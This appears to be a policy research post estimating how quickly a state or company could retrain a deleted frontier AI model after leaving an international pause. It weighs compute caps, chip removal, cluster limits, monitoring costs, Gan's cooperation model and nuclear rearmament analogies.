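| Beam | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6,144 GB300s | 7 days | 22 days | 3.2 |

Llama 3.1 is a less independent test, because its speed is part of the evidence for choosing 20%. Its actual duration is also calculated, by dividing Meta's 30.8 million chip-hours by the largest number of chips Meta used. If Meta used fewer chips for part of the run, the run took longer than this calculation gives.

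All three runs took longer than the formula predicts, so 20% may be slightly too high. With 17%, the formula would match the first two almost exactly. Beam falls well outside the factor of 1.5 allowed for utilization. Reflection was training its first open-weight model on new hardware, and a party rebuilding a model on unfamiliar chips might have similar trouble. Widening the utilization factor to 3 for such a party raises the overall factor from 7.4 to 9.5.

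These comparisons test only the speed of the chips. The formula used the correct C and number of chips, but a real forecast would have to estimate both. C and s together account for 94% of the variance. All three runs were also much smaller than a 2026 frontier run and far from their serial limits.

xAI's Grok 3 allows a rougher test at a larger scale, including setup. Epoch AI's record of the largest sites shows Colossus 1 reaching 100,000 H100e on 2 September 2024. Musk announced the end of pretraining 123 days later, and xAI released the model 45 days after that. Grok 3's training computation is uncertain, but half of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is a plausible figure for its pretraining. On 100,000 H100e at 20% utilization, that would take 72 days. Adding two weeks for reinforcement learning and the middle setup time of 60 days gives 146 days, compared with the 168 that passed between September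 and the release.

The close match is weaker evidence for the estimate than it appears, because Grok 3's last 45 days helped set the middle estimate for finishing a model. xAI's engineers also had research to do, since they were developing a new model rather than rebuilding an existing one. A direct test would require a developer to delete a frontier model and train it again, which no company is known to have done.

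## How the limits in an agreement change the answer

A cap on the size of training runs barely lengthens reconstitution time (T), because the chips stay in place. For a large country, removing chips adds months only if at least about 99% of the world's stock is gone. Deleting training code and data, or removing the fast links between chips, would add months and burden customers much less, but other countries would struggle to confirm the deletion.

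The table applies one limit at a time to a company that has 3.5 million H100e, a tenth of the world's stock, and wants to rebuild a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. It uses the middle setup time of 60 days. In every row except the first, the company has deleted the model.

| Limit | Effect on the formula | T |
|---|---|---|
| Capping training runs, with the old weights kept | C is zero | About 0 |
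| Capping training runs and deleting the weights | None | 80 days |
| Also deleting code and data, with the team dispersed | Setup takes 270 days | 290 days |
| Removing the fast links between chips | Setup takes 122 days | 142 days |
| Removing 90% of the world's chips | N falls to 3.5 million | 80 days |
| Removing 99% of the world's chips | N falls to 350,000 | 143 days |
| Halting research on efficiency | C stops falling | 80 days |

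### A cap on training runs

A party that leaves an agreement can ignore the cap, and it still has all its chips. A limit on pretraining loss has the same weakness, and so does Larsen and Dean's proposed limit on the share of computing power used for research. Gan points out that the stock of chips can also keep growing under any of these limits.

The level of the cap has little effect on reconstitution time. Suppose the target is a model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a party could continue training the largest model the agreement allowed. Under a cap of 10^26 it would have 4 × 10^26 FLOP left to do, and under a cap of 10^24 it would have almost the full 5 × 10^26. With 3.5 million H100e, the hundredfold lower cap would add only about 20 hours of computing.

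The same problem arises in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also called Plan A, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. In *Plan A*, a post about the scenario, Larsen (2026) relays a criticism from Tom Davidson, who calls the computing power held back from research "dry tinder" because companies could quickly redirect it if the agreement broke down. Larsen suggests exploring a version that relies mainly on limiting computing power instead of algorithms.

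Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in existence might give other countries too little time to stop a party that breaks out of the agreement. They rely on inspection and a readiness to act. Under their draft, chips would be gathered into declared data centres, where other countries could watch them more easily and disable them if necessary. But if nobody disabled them, having more chips in one place would make pretraining easier.

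A cap can lengthen T slightly by preventing engineers from practising on large runs, which makes the 14-day setup less likely than the 60-day one.

### Deleting models

Deleting the weights is the only limit that lengthens T for a model a party already has. In the example, it raises T from about zero to 80 days, or to 34 days if the company has prepared. Keeping the version from the end of pretraining would save only about six days, because pretraining is a small part of the total. Starting from an open-weight model could save no more than that unless the model was already close to the target.

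The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. That limit is a fiftieth of the low estimate for repeating a frontier model's reinforcement learning. The draft does not require parties to delete existing models, which would be futile for open-weight ones. A party that left the agreement could therefore resume training from its old weights, and might have a better model within about four weeks if it had prepared.

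Deleting the training code and data would delay a rebuild more, especially if the team had also dispersed. Customers would lose nothing directly, since running a model requires neither. Compliance would be hard to verify, because an inspector who watches a company erase its files still can't establish that nobody kept a copy.

### A cap on cluster size

An agreement could limit how many chips may work together. This would affect customers less than a limit on the total number of chips, because a company can serve a model from many small, separate groups. A cap of 1,000 H100e per group would allow six racks of 72 GB300s each, and a single rack has enough memory to run a model with a trillion parameters.

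The next table shows the computing time at 20% utilization if a party could not undo the cap and had to do the whole run on one group.

| Largest group (H100e) | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 145 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 40 years |
| 16 | 495 years | 2,480 years |

These times are upper limits, because many groups can share the work of reinforcement learning. Better methods for pretraining across small groups would shorten the times further. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore restricts research into decentralised training.

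A party that left the agreement would first try to undo the cap. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with low-bandwidth cables, which are fast enough for inference but too slow for training with 2025 methods. If buying and installing faster equipment took three months, setup time would rise from 60 to 122 days and T from 80 to 142 days. A party with the equipment in storage would need less time, so the agreement would have to cover switches and cables as well as chips.

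A limit built into the chips would be harder to remove. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest chips that work only in fixed groups, and clusters that shut down above a certain size. They acknowledge that these hardware changes are not ready to use. Scher and colleagues, drawing on an earlier study, expect good on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop.

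That estimate is for controls that can withstand secret tampering by a state that fears getting caught. A state that has openly left the agreement no longer has that fear, and its engineers can take the chips apart. Controls that are good enough for inspections might therefore add only months to T.

### A cap on total chips

Running the formula backwards gives the number of chips a party could have if the computation alone were to take a chosen time:

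**N × s = C / (P × u × time)**

The table uses u = 20%, or 40% of the 16-bit speed.

| Computing time | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32,000 H100e | 158,000 H100e |
| 1 year | 7,900 H100e | 39,600 H100e |
| 2 years | 4,000 H100e | 19,800 H100e |

The computation would take a year if a party had only about 7,900 reassignable H100e for the smaller model, or 39,600 for the larger one. These are 0.02% and 0.1% of the 35 million H100e probably working at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e. At that rate, Google would ship 7,900 H100e in less than nine hours and 39,600 in less than two days.

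The limit on the world's total chip stock depends on how much of it one party could use. If the United States could reassign 37% of all chips, the limit would be about 21,000 H100e for the smaller model, or 107,000 for the larger one.

The next table shows T after less extreme cuts. It uses the middle setup time and keeps each party's share of the remaining chips the same.

| Share of the world's chips removed | American effort, 10^26 FLOP | American effort, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Company with 10%, 10^26 FLOP | Company with 10%, 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
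|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 days | 88 days | 80 days | 88 days |
| 90% | 80 days | 88 days | 80 days | 101 days |
| 99% | 82 days | 171 days | 143 days | 473 days |
| 99.9% | 283 days | 3.2 years | 2.4 years | 11.5 years |

Removing 90% of the world's chips would not delay the American effort. The effort would still have 1.3 million H100e, enough to finish the computation within the serial limit. The number of chips would start to limit the effort at a cut of about 99%, and each further tenfold cut would make the computation take ten times as long.

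A party that left the agreement could also look for new chips instead of waiting years for a small cluster to finish. If chip factories kept running and the party could buy their output, a strict cap would probably hold for about as long as it takes to build a large data centre, which Finke puts at four to 12 months. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore allows its governing council, initially the United States and China, to limit annual chip production to enough to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses.

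If the parties dismantled the chip supply chain as well as the existing chips, Scher and colleagues think a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Any other limit would provide a far shorter delay.

### A halt to research on efficiency

Halting efficiency research stops C from falling after the halt begins, but it does not change T on that first day. Preventing that fall matters a great deal if chips are scarce and very little if they are plentiful.

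If C fell sixfold in a year, from 10^26 to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the company with 3.5 million H100e could pretrain in about three days instead of six, and T would fall from 80 to 77 days. Computing time for a party limited to 7,900 H100e would fall much more, from a year to two months. To keep it at a year, the agreement would have to lower that party's allowance to 1,300 H100e.

Scher and colleagues use slower improvement, threefold a year, but reach the same conclusion. If research continued, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. They also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, according to a study they cite.

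Al Ramiah and colleagues instead propose that an expert panel lower the limit when a new model reaches a known level of ability with less computation than before. This works for a legal cap on training runs, but lowering a cap on chips means taking away chips that people are using.

### The reasons for the draft's thresholds

The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of training above 10^22 FLOP. It also requires any group of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing power to be in a declared data centre that inspectors can monitor. Groups in declared data centres can be much larger than 16 H100e.

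The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says in a separate post that it would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous model either, so the institute chose a cap well below the amount used for the best current models. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

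The cap is also low because the institute expected one to two years to pass before an agreement took effect, and by then better methods would produce a more capable model from 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much compute to train. The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained with about that much compute have so far appeared harmless.

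Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips partly because few individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 50% of their 8-bit speed, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored group could therefore do small training runs, but a banned run would be impractical. At the 20% used elsewhere in these estimates, the times would be 18 days and five years.

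A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Even so, they accept that the limit may need to fall to 8 chips.

The thresholds are much stricter than existing law. One commenter on the institute's post predicted resistance because the European Union's special rules for the riskiest models start at 10^25 FLOP and California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26. Another argued that a plan should not depend on limits nobody can enforce. For example, if superintelligence took only 10^20 FLOP, one H100 could train it in little more than a day.

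### Whether 16 chips is too few

In an online discussion of the draft, a reader objected that a limit of 16 chips was too strict. The reader calculated that 16 chips at 50% utilization would need about 1,981 years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known training run. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader argued, the agreement could allow groups of about 64 H100s. Such a group would need about 50 years to train a frontier model even if methods became ten times as efficient.

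One of the draft's authors replied that most of the disagreement came from whether the amount to prevent was 10^24 or 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The author also recommended using the chips' 8-bit speed, 2 × 10^15 operations a second for each H100, which the draft assumes in its estimate of "one week" for 10^22 FLOP. The reader had used the 16-bit speed, 10^15. Both assume 50% utilization, so the reader's method would give two weeks.

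The reader's run is 500 times as large and the assumed chips are half as fast, so the run takes 1,000 times as long. This explains the whole gap, because 1,981 years divided by 1,000 is about two years, the draft's figure for 10^24 FLOP.

The reader's allowance for better methods was much too small if research continues. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold improvement takes about two years. The owner of 16 chips could wait seven years for better methods and then match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP model with a one-year run, taking eight years in total instead of 1,981. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the total would be about five years. The case for 64 chips therefore depends on halting efficiency research, which the draft also requires.

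Limited memory strengthens the reader's case. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to train a model with about 80 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, while the largest models have a trillion or more. With research halted, even 64 chips would be far too few to train a frontier model. But 64 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, while 16 would take two years, so the choice between the two limits depends on whether a model trained with that much compute could be dangerous.

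If a state left the agreement openly, the choice between a limit of 16 and 64 would make no difference, because the state would use its large declared data centres, which this limit does not affect.

### The dispute over Anthropic's figures

On 5 December 2026, the day after Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, the commenter backslashN called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Plan A can make research public because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use it. The commenter argued that if frontier models take so little computation, smaller unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train them, or might be already. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and that the pause would have to be shorter.

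Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models may have used more, and that what matters is how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that matching Fable 5 would still take 10^26 FLOP, and that matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

Nesov is right that the statement does not show that a dangerous model can be trained with little compute. But 10^26 FLOP is small compared with what the world's chips can perform. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan would let the United States be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites it could audit. At the end of 2026, the other 1.5% would be about 53,000 H100e, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in 55 days if they could all work together.

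According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's supporters reply that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects. This is reassuring if the danger comes from one country getting ahead of the others, but less so if any model above a certain level is dangerous by itself.

The new figures also make small clusters more important. Performing 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year takes a cluster of 39,600 H100e, well above the 10,000 that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate. Performing 10^26 FLOP in a year takes 7,900. If C fell tenfold again, it would take about 790, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could locate a cluster of that size. So backslashN's concern is justified for any plan that monitors only large clusters and allows efficiency research to continue.

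The reconstitution estimate does not apply equally to every agreement. A cap at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The institute's cap is a hundred times lower, and its draft agreement would also require monitoring of much smaller clusters and restrict research. The figures support stricter limits like these.

They change little about an open departure by a party with plenty of chips, whose T falls only from 88 to 80 days.

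### What tighter limits would cost

Monitoring is the cheapest option. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for Plan A's inspections would cost a few billion dollars, or perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Customers could keep using AI under monitoring, but T would stay as short as it is now.

That trade-off assumes that the monitoring tools work. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that they are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down until they are. A long shutdown would be a poor exchange, because customers would lose their services as if the chips had been destroyed, but the owner could switch the chips back on in days or weeks. A party that left the treaty wouldn't have to move customers off its chips before training on them.

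Permanently removing 90% of the world's chips would also cost a great deal and gain almost nothing, because T for an American national effort would not change. It would leave 3.5 million H100e, fewer than the roughly 4.1 million already used at the end of 2025 to serve the five largest developers' models and run the internal systems at Google and Meta. At $2 per H100e-hour, the removed chips would rent for about $550 billion a year.

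A 99% cut would leave 350,000 H100e for the whole world, about a seventh of what the five developers used to serve customers at the end of 2025. It would delay an American effort by two days for the smaller model and 83 days for the larger one. A cut deep enough to delay both models by many months would leave little commercial AI to protect.

Measures that lengthen setup time would burden customers much less. Dispersing the team and deleting code and data would add about 210 days to T, if everyone complied. The parties would have to remove 99.9% of the world's chips to delay an American effort to rebuild the smaller model by the same amount. Low-bandwidth links would add about two months, although some services would run more slowly.

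The cheaper measures are harder to trust, because a copied file or a rehired engineer could undo much of the delay. Inspectors can count destroyed chips, and a country would need a long time to replace them. Removing the fast links is a reasonable compromise, because inspectors can see the cables and most AI services could continue.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips but decided that the longer breakout time was not clearly worth the loss of their civilian use. The numbers support that decision when only some of the chips would be destroyed. There is a stronger case for destroying nearly all chips and dismantling the supply chain, because that could add a decade to the breakout time, but it would also end almost all the AI services the draft was written to preserve.

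## How the estimate changes during a pause, and whether others could respond in time

If chip production continued during a pause, a party that already had millions of chips could rebuild its old model hardly any faster than on the first day of the pause. But it could surpass that model much faster, which other countries have more reason to fear. Whether they could respond in time depends mainly on how quickly they decide and whether they have stayed as ready to rebuild as the party that left the pause.

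### More chips and better methods

Suppose a party needs 21 days of setup and 9 days of computation, and ignore the serial limit for now. If its stock of chips quadruples, which takes about 17 months at the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the computation takes just over two days. The total falls from 30 days to about 23, and adding more chips could not bring it below 21.

With the 28-day serial limit included, a large party gains nothing, because its computation for a model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP already takes less than 28 days.

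Small parties gain much more. With four times as many chips, a party with one site the size of Huawei's at Horinger would need 105 days for the same model instead of 239, assuming the middle setup time. The 520,000 H100e needed to finish this model's computation within the serial limit would make up 0.4% of the world's stock instead of 1.5%. More countries and companies could therefore rebuild a frontier model within three months as the pause went on.

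Better methods help large parties a little, because a model that takes less computation also has a shorter serial limit. If the training requirement (C) fell sixfold a year for two years, a model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 1.4 × 10^25. The shortest efficient pretraining run would fall from 14 days to less than three, and the main run from 28 days to 16. Finke notes that a cap on training computation would not prevent this.

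### Decay in staff and hardware

A pause can also lengthen reconstitution time (T), because people leave and forget. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) examines how countries could keep the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons after abolishing them. The difficulties it lists include relearning lost skills, keeping knowledgeable staff and preventing the programme from declining over time. Because AI engineers could keep working on permitted models, they would probably lose their skills more slowly than weapons designers who had stopped designing weapons.

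Hardware decay matters less, because a company with 3.5 million H100e would have to lose 85% of its chips before the computation took longer than the serial limit. AI chips probably last three to six years, so a loss that large could happen in a long pause if nobody replaced the chips, but not in a short one.

The table shows how T changes for this company over a two-year pause, for a model that originally took 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

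| Change during the pause | Computing time | Main run | Setup | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 days | 28 days | 60 days | 88 days |
| Chips grow 2.6-fold a year | 15 hours | 28 days | 60 days | 88 days |
| Half the chips fail | 8.3 days | 28 days | 60 days | 88 days |
| C falls sixfold a year | 3 hours | 16 days | 60 days | 76 days |
| C falls and the team rehearses | 3 hours | 16 days | 14 days | 30 days |
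| The team disperses and loses its code and data | 4.1 days | 28 days | 270 days | 298 days |

The team's readiness affects T far more than anything that happens to the chips, and it could improve towards the end of a pause. Finke warns that if an agreement has a fixed end date and developers are confident that nobody will renew it, they could spend the last months preparing for a larger effort. T might then be longest in the middle of the pause and shortest just before it ends.

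### Going beyond the old model

The extra chips become useful once a party has its old model back and starts to develop a better one, because they let it run more experiments at once.

The AI Futures Project shares Davidson's worry about "dry tinder", the computing power that an agreement holds back from research. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how the danger would grow under Plan A, in which the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 while software progress stops. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and, after another hundredfold increase by 2040, less than a day.

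These figures describe breakout time, not T, and they depend on the fivefold estimate, which nobody can test yet. But they show why a stable T can be misleading. A party might need 88 days to rebuild its old model whether it started in 2030 or 2033, but then need a year to reach superintelligence if it started in 2030 and two weeks if it started in 2033.

Banned algorithms add to the problem. Under Plan A, an international body decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a party leaving the agreement could adopt all the banned ones almost immediately.

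A pause can reduce total risk even if progress is faster afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single company that pauses while its computing power grows, and then passes later milestones faster than it would have without the pause. In that model, pausing early in the period of rapid progress reduces total risk, but pausing after about month 13 increases it. The benefit of an early pause could disappear if risk rises more than proportionally with speed.

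### Gan's model of the response window

Gan asks how long two rival countries could keep a pause going if each feared that the other was secretly developing AI. The leader is six months ahead. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader:

**follower's monthly progress = own research + diffusion rate × gap**

Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the time to catch up is:

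**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / diffusion rate**

Here u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

Gan infers the diffusion rate from the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measuring it. The project put the American lead over China at four to eight months, and thought China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. It expected catching up to take longer than the lead itself because much of China's progress comes from imitating American models and using American algorithms. With a 12-month catch-up time, the constant-speed version of Gan's model implies that 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four months, and 58% if it is eight. The full model, in which research accelerates, gives 81% for a six-month lead.

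During a pause that both countries respect, the gap stays the same. But in the model, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of the follower's own research every year. If the follower starts cheating on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7 months.

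The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. As the window shrinks, an inspection system that was fast enough becomes too slow. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause and inspectors discover it ten months later, the follower is already ahead.

### Gan's condition for cooperation

Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to comply. Each country's outcome has a score:

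| Outcome for a country | Score |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

The scores combine the value of surviving (1), the value of strategic control (4, or 2 for half of it), the probability of catastrophe and the cost of development. For example, if both countries pause, each has a 90% chance of surviving with half of the control and a development cost of 0.2, so its score is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

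A country that cheats scores 3.2 if the other country doesn't find out in time. If the other country does, it restarts its own programme, because racing scores higher (1.0) than waiting (0.6), and the cheater's score drops to 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%.

Monitoring intensity (m) is the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover an ongoing violation. With a window of w months, the chance that they discover it in time is 1 − e^(−m × w). That chance is 32% when m × w is 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring to reach the same chance.

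The countries will pay for only so much of it. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and each unit of monitoring costs 27, so neither would accept m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Gan calls cooperation supportable if the necessary monitoring costs no more than this:

**0.383 / w ≤ 0.0556**

The shortest window that satisfies the condition is 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

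| Start of cheating | Response window | Monitoring needed | Most the countries would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| Month 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| Month 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and voluntary cooperation is no longer supportable after that.

At the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating in this model, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the countries would be willing to pay for.

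### How much the result depends on its inputs

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative and says that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence. Some of the other inputs come from the AI Futures Project, which also offered several of its numbers only as examples. They include an 18-month period of rapid progress, a 75% chance of catastrophe without a slowdown and a 40% chance with strict regulation.

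The date of 18.9 months is therefore much less informative than the direction it moves. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation supportable until month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules it out from the start. The date falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research could push the date back to month 25.5, because cooperation would then be safer and worth more.

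The model's computing power also grows faster than the world's actual stock of chips. It increases about ninefold in 18.9 months. At 2.6-fold a year, that increase would take about 27 months, giving the countries perhaps eight more months.

The probabilities of catastrophe make an even larger difference. The scores are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the model's own simulation gives 80%. At 80%, a country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after about six months, and cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

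Cooperation is also harder between more equal rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even without diffusion. This is shorter than the critical window from the first day, but halving the cost of monitoring would make cooperation possible.

### Why Gan's months differ from the estimates in weeks

Gan estimates that a follower needs a year to cover a six-month gap, while a prepared company could rebuild a frontier model in about six weeks. These estimates are compatible because the follower has to discover methods it has never had, whereas the company is repeating a training run it has done before.

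The follower's own research is also very slow, only as fast as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. This exaggerates the gap in chips, since China has about a seventh as much computing power as the United States. But the answer would still be in months with a more realistic figure. Under Gan's formula for a follower without diffusion, a follower with a seventh of the leader's computing power would need about ten months to make up a six-month gap.

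Extra chips shorten the follower's catch-up time throughout the pause, because they let it run more experiments, but they don't shorten the company's T.

### Putting a one-month window into the formula

If rebuilding a frontier model were enough to win, and a party could do it in a month, Gan's condition would require 0.383 discoveries a month, or 6.9 times the monitoring that the countries would pay for. If the rebuilding time, T, were 88 days, the condition would still require 2.4 times what they would pay for. Of the three setup times, only the long one, which makes T about ten months, would satisfy the condition.

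This substitution may be unfair because an old model might not give the cheater a decisive lead. Gan's score of 3.2 for successful cheating assumes that the cheater gains all strategic control. With the other inputs unchanged, cheating would be better than cooperating only if it brought more than 78% of that control. A country could hardly expect that much from a model no better than those its rivals had before the pause. American companies were several months ahead of Chinese ones in 2026, and this lead did not allow the United States to stop Chinese development.

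In Gan's model, a leader that is overtaken during a pause can still reach the final milestone first. If the follower cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and the leader never responds, the follower overtakes the leader during the pause. But the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the milestone in month 39.6, before the follower. For the overtaking to matter, Gan has to assume that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it before either country reaches the milestone.

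The one-month window is more appropriate if a rebuilt model would quickly lead to something stronger. If Forethought is right about 2033, a party could rebuild in a month and reach superintelligence two weeks later, so the others would have about six weeks to respond.

T can also serve as the leader's response time in Gan's model. If the leader deleted its models at the start of the pause and needs 88 days to rebuild them, cooperation is supportable only while the follower's catch-up time is at least 9.8 months. The catch-up time falls below that around month 8 instead of month 18.9. Deleting models therefore makes an agreement less stable if it slows the responding country more than the cheating one.

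### Who would finish first

In an open departure, the others know about it on the first day. If they respond by rebuilding their own models, the departing party's head start is:

**head start = the others' T + their delay in deciding − the departing party's T**

The table assumes that the others take 30 days to decide and that both sides want a model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Departing party's T | Others' T | Result |
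|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 42 days | Departing party finishes 30 days earlier |
| 88 days | 88 days | Departing party finishes 30 days earlier |
| 42 days | 88 days | Departing party finishes 76 days earlier |
| 42 days | 298 days | Departing party finishes 286 days earlier |
| 88 days | 42 days | Others finish 16 days earlier |

If both sides have the same T, its length does not affect the head start. Doubling T for both would give diplomats more time to persuade the departing party to stop, but if they failed, that party would still finish 30 days ahead. A party that wants security therefore has a reason to keep its own T short, whatever T it wants the other side to have.

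An honest withdrawal would give the others more time. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than about 70% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. A party could use those months to clear its chips and test its software, and would then need about seven weeks for the main run and the finishing work. The others would therefore have nearly six months in total.

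Governments might take much longer than 30 days to decide. Ford cites the weapons inspector David Kay, who argued that leaders sometimes overlook violations because acknowledging them would force painful choices. Allied inspectors, for example, ignored German violations of the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars. Clear rules agreed in advance could reduce the delay. Brookings (2012) argues this for nuclear abolition, where a treaty would have to specify how major powers might rearm after a violation.

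The others could also try to stop the departing party instead of racing it. Plan A proposes that the United States build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and that China build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the other country to keep running. Forethought doubts that a country could detect a violation and destroy the data centres within days, which might be necessary if superintelligence were only days away. But rebuilding an old model takes at least a month, so a response within a week or two would be early enough to stop that.

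Forethought's greater doubt is whether a country would enforce the agreement. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but under Plan A it could deter enforcement, because the enforcing country would lose its own data centres in return. This objection applies at least as strongly when a country breaks the agreement only to restore an old model, since the danger would be smaller and the economic loss just as large.

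### Schell and Schelling on nuclear rearmament

Nuclear strategists have argued since 1946 about whether the ability to rebuild weapons would make a world without them safer. That year, a report for the US government proposed an international authority to run the most dangerous nuclear plants. Because the authority could not have stopped a country from seizing the plants on its own territory, the report suggested spreading similar plants among the major powers. If one country seized its plants, the others could then seize theirs, so none would be at a disadvantage.

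Jonathan Schell extended this idea in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. He argued that countries could abolish nuclear weapons without creating a world government, because everyone would still know how to build them. Countries would openly maintain an agreed level of readiness to rearm, so one that broke the agreement would soon face newly armed rivals and gain nothing. As he put it, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". Schell also insisted that the capacity to rearm had to survive a first strike, and thought that defences against a small, secretly built force would help.

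How long rearming would take mattered even then. In October 1984, a reader wrote to The New York Review of Books that Schell hoped deterrence would hold if countries could rearm in about a month. The British scientist Lord Zuckerman, whose review of the book there had reduced Schell's proposal to "agree to agree", replied that no country could rearm that quickly after getting rid of all its weapons.

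The economist Thomas Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, took the opposite view to Schell. He argued that to "have" the bomb means to have a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and by when. The United States took about five years to build its first two, whereas India might now need a few weeks or less. T is one entry in such a schedule for AI.

Schelling expected every former nuclear power to keep plans for rapid rearmament, along with a list of its rivals' facilities to attack. If a major war seemed likely, each would have to assume that the others were already rearming. The first to finish could bomb the others' facilities, or threaten to unless they stopped rearming, and Schelling concluded that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt". He allowed for deterrence of Schell's kind, in which countries make it known that they would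 promptly match any rearmament, but he thought the urge to strike first would dominate.

### Equal and unequal rebuilding times

Schell's argument is strongest when both sides need the same time to rebuild. If each can rebuild a model in 42 days and the other side responds immediately, the side that leaves the agreement gains no lead. Even a 30-day delay in responding matters little if the side that left cannot use its rebuilt model to stop the other from finishing its own.

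Schelling's argument does not require rivals to have different rebuilding times, because a short lead is enough if the winner can use it to disable the others. A handful of nuclear weapons could destroy a rival's factory days before it produced any. An AI model of late 2026 could help with cyberattacks, but it is doubtful that it could keep a major power's data centres offline for weeks. Schell's view therefore seems closer to the truth for old models. Schelling's becomes more convincing if so many chips have accumulated that a rebuilt model could lead to superintelligence within two weeks, because even a 30-day lead would be long enough to win.

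Schelling's case is stronger if some countries could rebuild faster than others. Ford describes the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's warning that a country with a large lead in rearmament might feel compelled to stop its opponent before it caught up. The slower country also has a reason to act early, by attacking data centres or keeping a secret copy of its model.

Among large parties, these inequalities would come more from differences in preparation than in chips, unless China had to pretrain at a single site. In that case, with the short setup time, the United States would finish at least six weeks before China, even if both started on the same day.

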